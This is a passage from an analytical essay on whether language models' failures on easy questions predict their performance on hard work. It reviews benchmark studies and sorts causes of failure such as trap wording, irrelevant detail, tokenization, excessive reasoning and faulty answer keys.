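Failing the easy version lowers the chance of solving the hard version in every row, but by very different amounts. For GPT-4 Turbo, the likelihood ratio is about 2 in code, 4 in mathematics and 5 in following instructions. For Claude 3 Opus in mathematics, failing the easy version makes almost no difference. In code and mathematics, after failing an easy problem, both models are still more likely than not to solve the hard problem that contains it.

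The link is easier to see in weaker models. Llama 2 70B solved 21% of the hard programming tasks overall, but only 8% of those whose easy version it failed.

### Checking the estimates

Yang and colleagues asked the smaller models every question 20 times. To save money on the large ones, they asked each question three times and stopped if at least one answer was right. Otherwise they continued until the first right answer or the 20th attempt, then divided the number of right answers by the number of attempts. If the model's true chance of success is *p*, the average result of this method is

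$$p + \sum_{k=4}^{20} \frac{p(1-p)^{k-1}}{k}$$

which is always too high. A true rate of 10% comes out at about 18% on average, and a true rate of 50% at about 53%. At 90% the error is negligible.

The method therefore overstates the models' performance most on problems they nearly always fail, where they are likely to get both versions wrong. The true figures in the last column are probably somewhat lower than the table shows, and the link between easy and hard failures somewhat stronger.

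Training on the test questions could also distort the results. The easy questions were public, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-4's training data contained a quarter of the programming tasks. A model that has memorised easy answers will fail fewer easy questions, which raises its consistency score without making it more consistent on new problems.

Yang and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the possible link between easy and hard failures each model showed. On their scale, 0% means no connection between a model's results on the two versions, and 100% means its chance of success falls by the same amount from the easy to the hard version in every pair. GPT-4 Turbo scored 35% in code and 85% in following instructions, and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.6% in mathematics. The upper end is only approximate, because if a model always solves a hard question, the formula gives it a chance above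 100% on the easy one.

### What the failure is evidence about

The researchers treat a model's answers to the two versions in any given pair as independent. This is reasonable because getting one version wrong doesn't affect how the model answers the other. But it means the link between easy and hard failures must come entirely from differences between pairs.

Suppose a model always solves both the easy and hard versions of 80 problems, and solves each version of another 20 half the time. Its accuracy is 90% on both versions. If it fails an easy question, the problem must be one of the 20, so its chance of solving the hard version is 50%. If it solves the easy question, that chance is 94%. A user who already knew the model's overall accuracy therefore learns from an easy failure that this problem is difficult for the model, but learns nothing about the other problems.

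Some of these problems may be difficult for models in general. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports that the relative difficulty of mathematics problems is reasonably consistent across groups of models. Some problems may also be faulty. The annotators started from the easy version, so an ambiguous sentence in it could remain in the hard version and cause models to fail on both.

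Other failures seem specific to one model, or even to one wording. Yang and colleagues found that models sometimes did worse on a question than on a harder version of it, and that the questions where this happened were totally different for different models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* includes an extreme example from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When asked "If √(x + 2) = 2, what is (x + 2)²?", the model chose the wrong option, but it chose the right one for all seven rewordings of the question. A user who happened to type the original wording would learn very little from the failure, even about how the model does on the same problem worded differently.

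The user in the running example wants to know about a contract, which is a different problem from 3913 + 92. The 19 models' mathematics scores allow a rough estimate of how much less an easy failure matters to someone who already knows which model they have. The estimate assumes that the user knows each model's average accuracy but may not know which model they have.

| Model the user has | Hard problems solved, before any failure | Harder version of the failed problem | Hard version of a different problem |
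|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 19, equally likely | 43% | 13% | 21% |
| Any of the four strongest, equally likely | 89% | 67% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93% | 78% | 93% |

If a user doesn't know which of the 19 models they have, an easy failure halves the success rate they should expect on unrelated hard problems. The models range from Llama 2 7B, which solved 5% of the hard mathematics problems, to Claude 3 Opus, which solved 94%. An easy failure is strong evidence that the user has one of the weaker models, as defenders of the ability argument say. If the user knows they have one of the four strongest models, the same failure lowers the expected success rate by less than one percentage point, because those four fail easy questions at similar rates.

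Most people who use a well-known model are closer to the second case than the first. But they may not know how well it summarises contracts. To estimate that from its performance on easy sums, they would need results on both tasks from the same models, which pairs of mathematics problems don't provide.

Training also affects how often the two kinds of failure go together. Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3 8B on 2,500 school mathematics problems each, varying the share of hard ones. Consistency generally rose with that share, although a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy problems raised it more than hard problems alone did. Training on hard questions doesn't always help with easy ones, as Kordi and colleagues' results on BBH showed.

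None of the 19 models is a reasoning model. A strong recent model might fail too few easy questions for this test to be useful, as Gemini 3 Pro's near-perfect score on the Korean exam suggests. If a model failed only three of the 298 easy mathematics problems in the pairs, the three harder versions would be far too few to show whether its failures on easy and hard problems go together.

### Patterns in one model's answers

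Another way to study the question is to look at all of a model's right and wrong answers in one subject. Psychologists who design tests analyze human test results this way, using person-fit statistics to find people whose answers are unusual for their score, such as those who solve the hardest questions but miss the easiest.

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied one of these statistics to 71 language models. They used 1,100 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 in each of 11 topics, and dropped those that didn't seem to measure the same ability as the rest of their topic. They estimated each question's model difficulty with a version of item response theory, so the results can show whether models fail questions that are easy for other models, but not whether they fail questions that people find easy.

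For each question, the fitted formula gives a model's chance *p* of answering correctly. The statistic, called *Zh*, starts from the log-likelihood of the model's whole set of answers, where *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\ell = \sum_i \left[ x_i \ln p_i + (1-x_i)\ln(1-p_i) \right], \qquad Z_h = \frac{\ell - E(\ell)}{SD(\ell)}$$

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting an easy question right and a 20% chance of getting a hard one right. The probability that it gets only the easy one right is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. The probability that it gets only the hard one right is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. Both results give the same score, but the second makes *Zh* much lower. The researchers treated values below −1.96 as anomalous. If the formula were right, only about one set of answers in 40 would fall that low.

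Strong models' answers mostly fell in the normal range. Anomalous patterns were much more common among models with low ability in a topic, though some appeared at every level of ability. This somewhat supports using model difficulty to predict strong models' failures, at least within one medical topic.

The weak models' anomalies may have little to do with easy failures. Most of the weak models that correctly answered three or more very hard questions (those that fewer than 20% of models could solve) fell below the threshold. Luo, Wu and colleagues attribute this pattern to sensitivity to question format, but lucky guesses could also produce it. In their formula, a weak model's chance on a very hard question approaches zero, but a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, or on three out of 12 very hard questions on average.

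The researchers also divided the questions into five difficulty levels and looked for models that did better on a harder level than on an easier one. Mistral 7B showed the expected pattern, solving 73.1% of the questions on the easiest level and 2.6% on the hardest. But OpenAI's Codex Mini, the third-strongest model overall, solved 88.5% on the easiest level and 98.1% on the next.

More than two dozen other models had some reversal of this kind, but many are tiny. Claude 3 Opus gained half a percentage point, and for several models the gain rounds to zero. Even if the researchers used all 1,100 questions, five equal levels would hold 220 each, so a difference of up to about five points between two levels could be due to chance.

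Even the larger reversals may come from differences in how sharply questions separate strong models from weak ones, which the formula represents as a slope, rather than from strange behavior by a model. Suppose one question has a difficulty of −4 and a slope of 0.5, and another has a difficulty of −1 and a slope of 2. A model of average ability has an 88% chance of answering either correctly. A model two units above average has a 95.3% chance on the first and a 99.8% chance on the second, so it does better on the more difficult question. If the five levels follow the fitted difficulty, strong models could do worse on the easiest level because it contains more low-slope questions. Most of the strong models' reversals are between the two easiest levels, which fits this explanation.

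One of the weakest models, a version of CodeLlama, solved 9.6% of easy questions and 13.7% of medium ones. Its overall score of 14.8% is lower than random guessing among six options would achieve. The models had to reply with a single letter, and the program that extracted their answers rejected unclear replies. Many of this model's failures were therefore probably formatting errors, which would be as likely on easy questions as on hard ones.

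The formula predicted answers well. The researchers estimated the questions' difficulty from 57 models, estimated each remaining model's ability from 80% of the questions, and predicted whether it would answer the rest correctly. With all 1,100 questions, 81.2% of the predictions were right. Always predicting a wrong answer would have been right about 55% of the time, since the models' average score was 45%. Ability and difficulty therefore explain much, but not all, of which questions a model fails.

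### Models that pass hard exams and fail a family puzzle

Comparing models can also show whether the ones that fail easy questions are the ones that fail hard questions. The best-known case where they aren't comes from *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024). The paper told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has four sisters and one brother, the answer is five, because Alice is also her brother's sister.

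Each model answered four versions of the puzzle, which used different small numbers. It tried every version at least 30 times with each of three sets of instructions, one of which told it to think carefully and check its work. Most models were right less than 20% of the time, and Cohere's Command R+ and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B were never right. GPT-4o did best at 65%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 43%.

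Many of the models that failed the puzzle scored well on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with most questions harder than the puzzle. Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo scored close to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on MMLU but did far worse on the puzzle. Someone who knew only the MMLU scores could not have predicted which models would fail the puzzle.

This is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because when most models score close to zero on the puzzle, there is no meaningful ranking to compare with another test's. When both tests separate the models, their rankings sometimes match. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, scored 82%. Across three kinds of Alice puzzle, GPT-4o averaged above 30% and GPT-4o-mini below 10%. Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost the same pattern. In both pairs, the model that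 did worse on the easy puzzle also did worse on the hard exam, and the gap was much larger on the puzzle.

Other comparisons are harder to explain by a single ability. NuminaMath-7B won a competition in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, but it almost never solved the Alice puzzle. The two results may come from different systems, because a competition entry can use aids such as running code or voting over many attempts, while the puzzle test measured single answers. OpenAI reported that its small reasoning model o1-mini beat the larger o1-preview on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. But on a longer puzzle about Alice's cousins, o1-preview was right nearly every time and o1-mini almost never. Many people might get that puzzle wrong, because it involves two sides of a family and several subtractions, but it should still be much easier than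 AIME.

GPT-4 solved the puzzle nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but failed nearly every time when she had four sisters and one brother, though no person would consider either version harder. A user who tried only one version would have misjudged how GPT-4 would do on the other. If its performance on one easy puzzle is such a poor guide to its performance on another that differs only in its numbers, it is unlikely to be a good guide to how GPT-4 will handle a contract.

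When Nezhurina and colleagues changed the puzzle's final question to ask how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has or how many girls there are, most models were right almost every time. The models, including NuminaMath-7B, could handle the family words and the addition that the puzzle required, so failing the original puzzle didn't mean a model would fail every question about a family.

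### Later tests of the puzzle

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released shortly after the first version of the paper, solved three of the four variations of the original puzzle every time. It did much worse on a similar puzzle about Alice and Bob that Nezhurina and colleagues hadn't yet published. The researchers suspected that its training data had included questions like the original.

To see whether training could produce this result, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, which almost never solved the puzzle, on many examples with different numbers. It then solved most versions of the original nearly every time, even with Alice's name changed to Bob, but still did poorly on the puzzle about both Alice and Bob. This shows that training can teach a model a famous answer without the skill behind it, as may have happened with "strawberry", though it doesn't prove that Anthropic did the same with Claude.

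*OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that on a version of the puzzle about Alice's male and female friends, reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) strongly outperformed much larger models that weren't trained to reason. But models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model still varied widely in accuracy between versions of the puzzle that differed only in their numbers. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less and were right more often.

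The later, peer-reviewed version of the Alice study, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), likewise reports that reasoning models have clearly improved but still vary strongly. Even o1-preview, which was almost perfect on the cousins puzzle, had trouble with a puzzle about two circles of colleagues, getting it right less than 60% of the time with one set of numbers and more than 80% with another. These retests don't cover the strongest models of 2026, which may solve all the published puzzles, either because they reason better or because the puzzles were in their training data.

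### How much one ability explains

Despite these counterexamples, there is good evidence that models that do well on easy questions tend to do well on hard ones. In the mathematics pairs, the same nine models did best on both the easy and hard versions, in the same order. A shared order is most likely on this kind of test, because both versions come from the same problems.

Different medical tests agree less closely. Luo, Wu and colleagues compared their rankings with several outside evaluations of the same models, including doctors' preferences, judgments of safety and open-ended questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is easy to turn into a bet. If one model beats another on the first test, the chance that it also beats it on the second is, ignoring ties,

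$$P = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

The three collections of exam questions had an average τ of 0.77 with one another, which means they ranked a pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time. Six outside evaluations had an average τ of 0.49, or the same order about 75% of the time. The second average is probably a little high, because the researchers included only evaluations whose rankings agreed with their own by more than chance would easily explain. One evaluation they left out, a test of summarising medical notes, had slightly negative agreement. With only 14 models, that result could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a model's skill at exam questions carries over to summaries, which are closer to what the user with the contract needs.

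GPT-5 ranked first overall but was best in only eight of the 11 medical topics. In communication skills, Kimi K2, which ranked around tenth to twelfth overall, beat it by about one unit of ability. The screening left only 31 questions in that topic, so this difference is uncertain.

Jinwen Luo and colleagues compared two models with nearly equal totals but different strengths, and that pair is not an isolated case. Among the 1,348 models in their data, a small model from Microsoft's Phi-3 family and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differed by only 14 right answers out of 5,761, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of them was right. This alone doesn't refute the ability model, because if two models each had a 56% chance of answering every question correctly, exactly one would be right on about half of the questions by luck.

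The differences between tasks are too large to be luck, however, since each task had about 250 questions. The Phi model got 92% of the questions about adjective order right and the DeepSeek model got 56%, but on geometric shapes, Phi got 22% and DeepSeek got 56%. A user who saw DeepSeek make a mistake with adjectives would be wrong to expect it to do worse than Phi with shapes.

The same study shows that difficulty may have almost nothing to do with which questions a model fails. One task, Web of Lies, asks whether a person in a short story is telling the truth. The model BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Both scored about 50%, and each result is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. If BgGPT failed an easy question on this task, we should therefore expect it to fail every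 other question whose answer is "No", regardless of difficulty, and to get the rest right.

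## Why models fail easy questions, and whether the same causes act on hard ones

Knowing why a model failed can be more useful than knowing how hard the question was, as with BgGPT's mistakes on Web of Lies. If the user knew why the model got 3913 + 92 wrong, they could ask whether the same cause is present in the contract.

Some causes of failure, such as irrelevant detail, are probably more common in long, hard tasks than in short, easy ones. Others affect only a narrow range of tasks. Sometimes the model's answer was correct but was marked wrong because of an error in the test.

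### Trap questions

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark modelled on the question about walking or driving to the car wash. The researchers gave 12 models 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as stated, each including numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes only if it points out the problem and doesn't then give a plan or a result. The table shows the pass rates of the two strongest models and the weakest.

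| Kind of trap | Example | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Carrying water in a slotted spoon | 30.3% | 52.8% | 6.2% |
| Wrong surroundings | Lighting a lighter at a depth of 50 metres | 45.7% | 39.0% | 6.7% |
| Impossible timing or biology | Buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain | 62.5% | 42.9% | 8.0% |
| Broken rule | Paying with a photograph of banknotes | 63.1% | 46.4% | 11.1% |
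| All items | | 54.8% | 45.5% | 8.8% |

These rates are far lower than a user would ordinarily see, because Wu and colleagues tested each candidate request on a strong reasoning model while building the benchmark. They kept the versions it failed and rewrote the ones it got right.

The differences between models are more useful. MiniMax-M2.7 fails 91% of the items and Claude Opus 4.7 fails 45%, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is about 2. If a user expects a model to solve half of the hard items but can't tell whether it is as weak as MiniMax-M2.7 or as strong as Claude Opus 4.7, a failure should lower that estimate to about 40% and a pass should raise it to about 72%.

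Wu and colleagues also measured how often models fail the same items. For each pair of models, they divided the number of items both failed by the number at least one failed. The overlap was highest among the weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like any other model's. They conclude that weak models converge on the same blind spots. But two models that each fail 90% of the items at random would have an overlap of 0.82, compared with 0.33 for two that each fail half at random. Weak models would therefore have a high overlap even if their failures were unrelated. The table is better evidence that blind spots differ, since GPT-5.5 does much better than Claude Opus 4.7 on missing prerequisites and worse on everything else.

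The proposed mechanism is that the numbers make a request look like a familiar planning problem, and the model starts calculating before it checks whether the plan can work. Often the model mentions the problem and carries out the request anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44.0% of all items. Wu and colleagues took cases of this kind from four models and asked the underlying factual question by itself, and the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers infer that models have the relevant knowledge and that the framing suppresses it. That is convincing for these cases, but the models had already shown the knowledge by mentioning the problem. The experiment doesn't cover cases in which a model didn't mention the problem, which made up most of DeepSeek-R1's failures.

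The same cause can act on any hard task with an unstated requirement. Suppose a contract lets the user cancel within 30 days of delivery, and the supplier hasn't delivered yet. A model asked for the last day to cancel may calculate a date even though the 30 days haven't started. A general instruction can reduce the risk. When Wu and colleagues told two models to check first whether the task was feasible, both models' pass rates rose substantially. Making the model write a formal verdict before continuing helped less, perhaps because it wrote the verdict and then ignored it.

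### Irrelevant detail

Pass rates in the car-wash benchmark fell as requests contained more numbers, but requests with many numbers may also differ from the others in other ways. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) avoids this difficulty by comparing two versions of the same problem. It also provides the most direct evidence on whether a cause of failures on easy questions acts on hard ones, because its problems come from graduate microeconomics.

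Akimitsu wrote 60 problems and made a copy of each with an added passage that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer or the way to reach it. The typical problem has 226 words and the typical passage 37. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, with and without a request to explain. They got 58.7% of the original problems right, and the passage lowered their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. All but one of the models did worse with the passage, and the worst affected lost 27.3 points.

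In economics problems of this kind, the solver first has to decide which situation applies, such as whether a budget limit matters, and the arithmetic depends on that decision. The passage seems to interfere with that decision. When the models had to explain their answers, the share of explanations with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, almost as much as the share of correct answers. The share of answers that followed from the reasoning hardly changed (85.9% and 84.6%), so a user who read a wrong answer would usually find a coherent argument for it.

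Each model first rated the difficulty of the original problems without solving them. The table groups the problems by those ratings.

| Model's own rating | Correct without the passage | Correct with it | Share of correct answers lost | Problems never solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 26% | 14.2% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 21% | 12.8% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 17% | 20.4% |
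| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 16% | 42.3% |

The loss was 17.6 points on the problems that models rated easiest and 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. This pattern is less certain than the overall effect. A passage can't lower a model's score on a problem the model never solves, and the hardest quarter has three times as many such problems as the easiest. When Akimitsu left these problems out, the relation between rating and loss weakened by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The ratings were also only weakly related to success, and they don't measure how hard people find the problems.

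The experiment does establish that a few dozen irrelevant words can lower strong models' accuracy on work that is hard for people. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the 17 models that reason by default and by 13.9 for the five that have no reasoning mode, a difference that chance could easily explain. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the irrelevant words.

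Many passages in a contract look relevant to the payment total but aren't. If the model got a sum wrong because the message also mentioned an invoice number, the user has good reason to worry about how it will handle the contract. They have little reason to think another model would do better, since irrelevant details can mislead nearly all models.

This evidence has some limits. An AI model, Grok 4.3, graded the answers, although a second model agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data, so few people can check that the added passages are irrelevant.

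### Letters and tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. A common word is often a single token, and a rare one may need several. The tokenizer replaces each token with a number, and the model works only with those numbers. If "strawberry" arrives as "str", "aw" and "berry", the three numbers don't show that the last chunk contains two r's. The model must have learned that from its training text, for example from passages that spell words out.

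Digits can cause similar trouble. Some tokenizers cut numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 3913 might arrive as "391" and "3". To add or subtract 92, the model then has to match the 2 with the lone 3, which a person can see from how the digits line up.

Tokens make such tasks harder for a model than they look, but they explain fewer failures than people often think, as Woolf's "blueberry" test showed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, the study in which models missed the word "loll", offers a closer test using the New York Times game Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters, one of them compulsory. It tested three families of models in 39 configurations on 58 puzzles. The researchers list ten words that more than 80% of people found and that models missed more than 92% of the time. One is "data", which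 91.1% of people found and models missed 93.8% of the time. Others are "papa", "momma" and "annotation".

No model listed a word with a forbidden letter in its final answer, which is evidence against the explanation that models missed these words because they couldn't see the letters. Within the Qwen family, whose members share a tokenizer, the number of tokens in a word also didn't help predict which words the models missed, once the researchers controlled for its length in letters. The researchers suggest instead that models rarely produce words with doubled or repeated letters unless the surrounding text calls for them, but the study didn't test this.

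Weak models also raise the miss rates substantially. Thirty of the 39 configurations were Qwen models, the best of which found only 23% of all words, while the best GPT-5-mini configuration found 68%. But weak models can't explain all the misses. Even if every success with "data" came from the nine Claude and GPT configurations, those nine would have found it only about 27% of the time. People also had an advantage because the game offers them hints.

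Neither explanation gives the user much reason to worry about a contract summary, but either could matter when the model checks the account numbers in the payment schedule. A model that can run a program can avoid most of these errors, because the program handles letters and digits directly.

### Too much reasoning

Reasoning models usually do better when they reason for longer, but on some easy questions they do worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models something like "You have an apple and an orange", added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities and the like, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. With little or no reasoning, all the models were nearly perfect. As the researchers raised Claude Opus 4's reasoning allowance, its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90%. When the irrelevant material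 was computer code, accuracy dropped to about 80%.

The researchers also ran the models without setting how long they should reason, asked each question five times and ranked the answers by length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. This is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. R1's accuracy did not fall in this way when the researchers set the reasoning allowance.

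In their reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant statements, as though every number in the question had to be used. A question's resemblance to a famous puzzle could also mislead them. One question gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often identified this as the birthday paradox and began to solve it. Adding more irrelevant statements tended to improve accuracy on this question, most clearly for OpenAI's o3, probably because they hid the resemblance. Removing irrelevant statements can therefore make errors from another cause more likely.

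Accuracy declined similarly on some of the harder tasks. On logic puzzles that require filling in a grid from a list of clues, the longest answers from Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1 were less accurate than the shortest ones. The longest answers also contained more second-guessing and more attempts at trying every arrangement. But the results were mixed when the researchers set how much the models could reason. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning grew longer.

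Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it other students' real grades largely corrected this. A model might make a similar error in business forecasting, where plausible explanations are easy to find but few of them matter.

On standard sets of school arithmetic problems, however, longer reasoning did no harm, and on the Korean entrance exam it helped much more often than it hurt. An easy failure caused by too much reasoning may even be a good sign for some hard tasks. With a larger reasoning allowance, the same model may miscount the fruit more often and still solve more of the difficult mathematics problems.

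Developers may be able to fix this problem with training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning got longer, and a model given ordinary training did not clearly benefit from longer reasoning. After the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning and penalised wasted steps, accuracy reached 77.1%. The reasoning was only about 35 to 40 tokens long, so the result may not carry over to models that write thousands of tokens.

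### Missing intermediate quantities

Hard tasks often require a model to work out a quantity that the user didn't ask for. For example, to say whether the payments in a contract exceed an agreed limit, the model needs their total. If it gets the total wrong, it may get the harder question wrong even if it understands the clause about the limit.

Researchers seldom know which intermediate quantities a task requires of a large language model, or whether the model computes them. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, therefore trained small neural networks on an artificial task whose structure is fully known. In each round, the network sees a board with four weights distributed among five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1. A total of 2 or more turns a hidden switch on, a total of 1 or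 less turns it off, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next board, and the network has to predict those odds.

Tsiokos trained some networks only on the predictions. A simple classifier could then read the slot-1 total from the networks' internal states for 97–98% of boards, but the other totals for only 5–10%, and those had become less readable during training. Testing these networks on the slot-3 total would probably reveal many failures on a very easy question, none of which would matter for the predictions.

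Average prediction error was tiny, but in three runs of a follow-up experiment the networks treated 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards as belonging to the wrong category. Nearly all of these boards had totals close to one of the two cutoffs, where a small mistake in the total changes the category.

Other networks learned to output the totals as well, but their predictions didn't use those outputs. They misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When Tsiokos connected the outputs to the prediction, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39, so part of the problem was that the totals weren't reaching the part of the network that made the prediction. In a related comparison without the connection, the network's own totals gave the right category for most of the boards it misread, so a network can answer the easy question correctly and still fail the hard one that depends on it.

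Training on the harder task can also damage the easier skill. Tsiokos started with networks that computed the totals correctly for all 1,555 possible sequences of weights in a slot, then trained them on the predictions alone. After one training step, the networks computed the totals correctly for only 393, 5 and 518 sequences. If something similar happens in language models, it could help explain how a new version can improve on hard questions without improving on easy ones.

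That assumption is very uncertain, because the networks aren't language models, they have about 40,000 parameters each, and Tsiokos ran only three per condition. The lower layer also doesn't explain all the errors. Of 42 sequences of boards with large prediction errors, 20 involved a misread board, three involved the network's memory of earlier boards, and 19 remain unexplained. Some networks still missed the required accuracy after Tsiokos supplied the exact totals.

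For the contract, it helps to check which intermediate quantities the work needs. If the wrong sum is one of them, the failure carries over directly. The user can ask for the total separately, correct it and give it back to the model. This also tests whether the model uses the corrected total.

### Errors in the test

Sometimes the model is right and the answer key is wrong, or the question has no right answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from 15 well-known benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and examined by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. For example, one problem describes ten cattle stalls and then refers to "the twenty stalls". The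 method misses a bad question if all the models give the answer in the key, so the true number of errors is probably higher than the number they found.

| Benchmark | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Apparent errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (longer word problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

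About three quarters of the failures on SVAMP questions were therefore not the models' fault. In the Winograd test, nearly all the failures were the models' own mistakes. One question describes a person who stirred coffee with a pen and found that "it got full of ink". Most of the models wrongly answered that "it" was the pen.

Faulty questions make easy failures less informative. Suppose that strong models fail 1% of sound easy questions and weak models fail 20%, but a tenth of the easy questions are faulty and both kinds of model fail half of those. Weak models are then only about 4 times as likely as strong ones to fail an easy question, instead of 20 times. The user who expected the model to answer half of the hard questions correctly would lower that estimate to 32% after an easy failure, instead of 23%.

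After cleaning, the remaining errors separated strong models from weak ones well. Over the 14 benchmarks without images, OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting made 13 errors on 2,752 questions, and Mistral Small made 275, about 21 times as many. That ratio is close to the one assumed in the ability argument, but it compares the best and worst of the 24 models tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came second, made only 3 times as many errors as o1. All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier.

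Cleaning also revealed patterns in the real errors. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up when the result of a division was already a whole number. For example, it correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then added one. It made this error in 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Both errors could easily recur when a model reads a contract, where it may have to work out which of two deadlines comes second or how many equal instalments cover a debt.

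Checking every failure by hand takes a long time. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a way to pick out suspicious questions from models' answers alone. They used the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks and fitted a version of the item response formula with four parameters for each question:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{d-c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

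Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty and *a* the steepness of the curve. The formula approaches *c* for very weak models and *d* for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. In the second version, the strongest models always disagree with the key. If that version fits better, the key is probably wrong.

The method flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key. The 3% is about 550 questions, so the method missed roughly four in ten of the faulty questions. GPT-5.4 also classified which keys were wrong, using assessments from several strong models, so the figures may partly measure how often strong models agree.

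When a question's answer key is wrong, strong models are marked wrong more often than weak ones, so the likelihood ratio is below 1 and the apparent failure is weak evidence in the model's favor. Land and Bikel also found errors from GSM8K in newer benchmarks built from it, so a critic who cites the same failure in three benchmarks may be counting one benchmark error three times.

The user can make this kind of mistake too, so they should check that they have the right answer, 4005, before drawing any conclusion from the wrong sum.

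### Telling the causes apart

The easiest way to check for a lasting cause is to ask the same question again. If a model slips at random on 2% of simple sums, it has only a 2% chance of slipping again on the same sum, while a lasting cause would make a second failure likely. A second failure therefore multiplies the odds of a lasting cause by up to 50, compared with the user's odds after the first. Repetition can't show what the cause is, and a wrong answer that stays the same may look more trustworthy than it should. In Akimitsu's experiment, the irrelevant passage made models without a reasoning mode slightly more consistent but less accurate.

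After that, the user can change one thing at a time. If a change fixes the answer, there may still have been more than one cause. For example, a model may miscount the fruit only when it has both irrelevant statements and a large reasoning allowance, so removing either would help. But the user then knows that the model can do the task under some conditions, and can try to create them for the contract.

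| Cause | Telltale sign | Quick check | What the failure implies for hard work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The answer changes from one attempt to the next | Repeat the question | Matters mainly for long tasks, where small error rates add up |
| Trap wording | The answer would suit a more familiar question | Rephrase, or tell the model to check first that the request makes sense | Expect mistakes where a task has an unstated requirement |
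| Irrelevant detail | The working uses facts it doesn't need | Remove the detail | Expect mistakes in long or cluttered documents, even from strong models |
| Letters and tokens | The mistake concerns letters, digits or positions | Allow tools, or separate the characters with spaces | Little, unless the task depends on exact characters |
| Too much reasoning | The working reaches the right answer and then leaves it | Ask for a short answer | Little for tasks that need long reasoning, more for judgments with many plausible factors |
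| Missing intermediate quantity | Similar questions come out right except near a cutoff | Ask for the quantity separately, then supply the right value | Expect failure wherever the work needs that quantity |
| Error in the test | Strong models "fail" more often than weak ones | Work out the answer by hand | None |

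## What people infer from an easy failure, and what the inference costs them

Most people who see a model get 3913 + 92 wrong will decide how far to trust it without repeating the question, rewording it or studying the working. They will probably judge the model much as they would a person.

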